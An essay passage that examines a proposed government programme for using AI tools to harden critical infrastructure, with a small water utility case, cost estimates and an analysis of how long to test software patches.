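Ee and Kraprayoon want a government programme, named after the COVID-19 vaccine programme, to do what Glasswing leaves undone. They argue that early access to a model, like a lockdown, provides time but doesn't solve the underlying problem. That time is getting shorter. The AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 trailed the leading models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

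The proposal begins with a decision about whom to help first. One way is to choose by reach and improve the tools of cloud companies and security firms that already serve thousands of customers. Another is to choose by consequences, starting with energy, water, transport and communications. Ee and Kraprayoon would also consider how long each service takes to recover, since a power grid with good safety systems may be back within hours while a damaged water plant could take days. Software that many sectors share would also get early attention.

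The programme would then turn general models into tools for particular jobs. National laboratories would supply digital twins of industrial control systems, AI companies would supply models and computing power, and the people who run the equipment would try each version and report any problems. The tools would get more freedom to act alone only as they proved reliable. The government could pay for this work directly, as UPGRADE does, or promise to buy tools that met a set standard.

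Finally, engineers would go to the organisations and install the tools alongside staff. Ee and Kraprayoon cite Palantir, a software company that places its engineers with military customers. They also cite a suggestion by Kamile Lukosiute of the research organisation GovAI for a national service programme to train people for this work. Ee and Kraprayoon hope banks and pension funds will help pay, because a collapse in software security would hurt them too. That seems optimistic, since each bank would benefit whether or not it contributed.

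### A small water utility

An attack in November 2023 is a good test of the proposal. Hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, whose water authority serves several thousand customers. US agencies thought the attackers had probably found the controller on the public internet and logged in with a default password. Staff switched to manual operation, and the water stayed safe.

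Somebody needed to change a password and disconnect a controller, and a powerful model for finding unknown flaws would not have helped with that. Utilities like this one often lack the time, money and staff for such work, as Sabin wrote for Axios about critical infrastructure generally. The visiting engineers would therefore help a small utility more than any other part of the proposal, and they could start before the AI tools were ready.

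Choosing whom to help is harder. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. Sending two engineers to each for two weeks would take about 4,400 person-years and cost nearly $900 million at $200,000 per person-year. Ranking utilities by the number of people they serve would put most small ones at the bottom. But internet scans can find exposed controllers cheaply, and visiting the 2,000 most exposed utilities would cost about $36 million.

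After that, an AI assistant could keep a list of the utility's equipment, check for new patches from manufacturers and explain in plain language whether they mattered. It shouldn't change the pump settings by itself. A small utility may have a pump controller that no laboratory has copied, so the programme would do better to build copies of the few dozen most common models than to promise a tool for everything.

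Maintenance is the weakest part of the plan. The operator who learned to use the assistant may retire, and the free credits may run out. One permanent engineer shared by 50 utilities could handle maintenance for $4,000 a year per utility. The 2,000 utilities in the example would need 40 engineers, at a total cost of $8 million a year. A government that won't commit to paying this should probably stick to passwords, disconnected controllers and practice at running the pumps by hand, because these continue to help after the visitors leave.

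### Can patching be too fast?

Speeding up patches can cause the failures a programme is trying to prevent. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and forced hospitals to cancel appointments. The update changed the data that CrowdStrike's software used to recognise attacks rather than fixing a vulnerability, but a careless patch could do the same damage. Ee and Kraprayoon accept that developers and administrators have to test patches carefully.

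A hypothetical example shows when testing a patch is worth the delay. Suppose an untested patch has a 5 per cent chance of stopping a hospital's records system for two days, and a successful attack would stop it for ten. A three-day test catches 80 per cent of faulty patches, and other users have found all the faulty patches by day 30.

| Hospital's choice | Expected days lost if the daily chance of attack is 0.1% | Expected days lost if it is 1% |
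|---|---|---|
| Install at once | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Test for three days | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Wait 30 days | 0.30 | 2.6 |

For an ordinary flaw, testing the patch briefly is better than installing it untested or waiting a long time. Once attackers are using the flaw, the hospital should install the patch immediately or disconnect the system until it can. The objection therefore supports a few days of testing but does little to justify a delay of 491 days.

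Hospitals should test patches for longer when a bad one could stop equipment that keeps patients alive, such as a ventilator. In the meantime, they should put that equipment on a separate network that intruders can't easily reach. AI-written patches also need more testing than most, since experts rejected about a sixth to a fifth of those from the two best teams in DARPA's contest.

Suppliers can reduce the risk of widespread crashes by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed. A public programme could require every supplier it pays to release updates in stages and provide an easy way to return to the old version.
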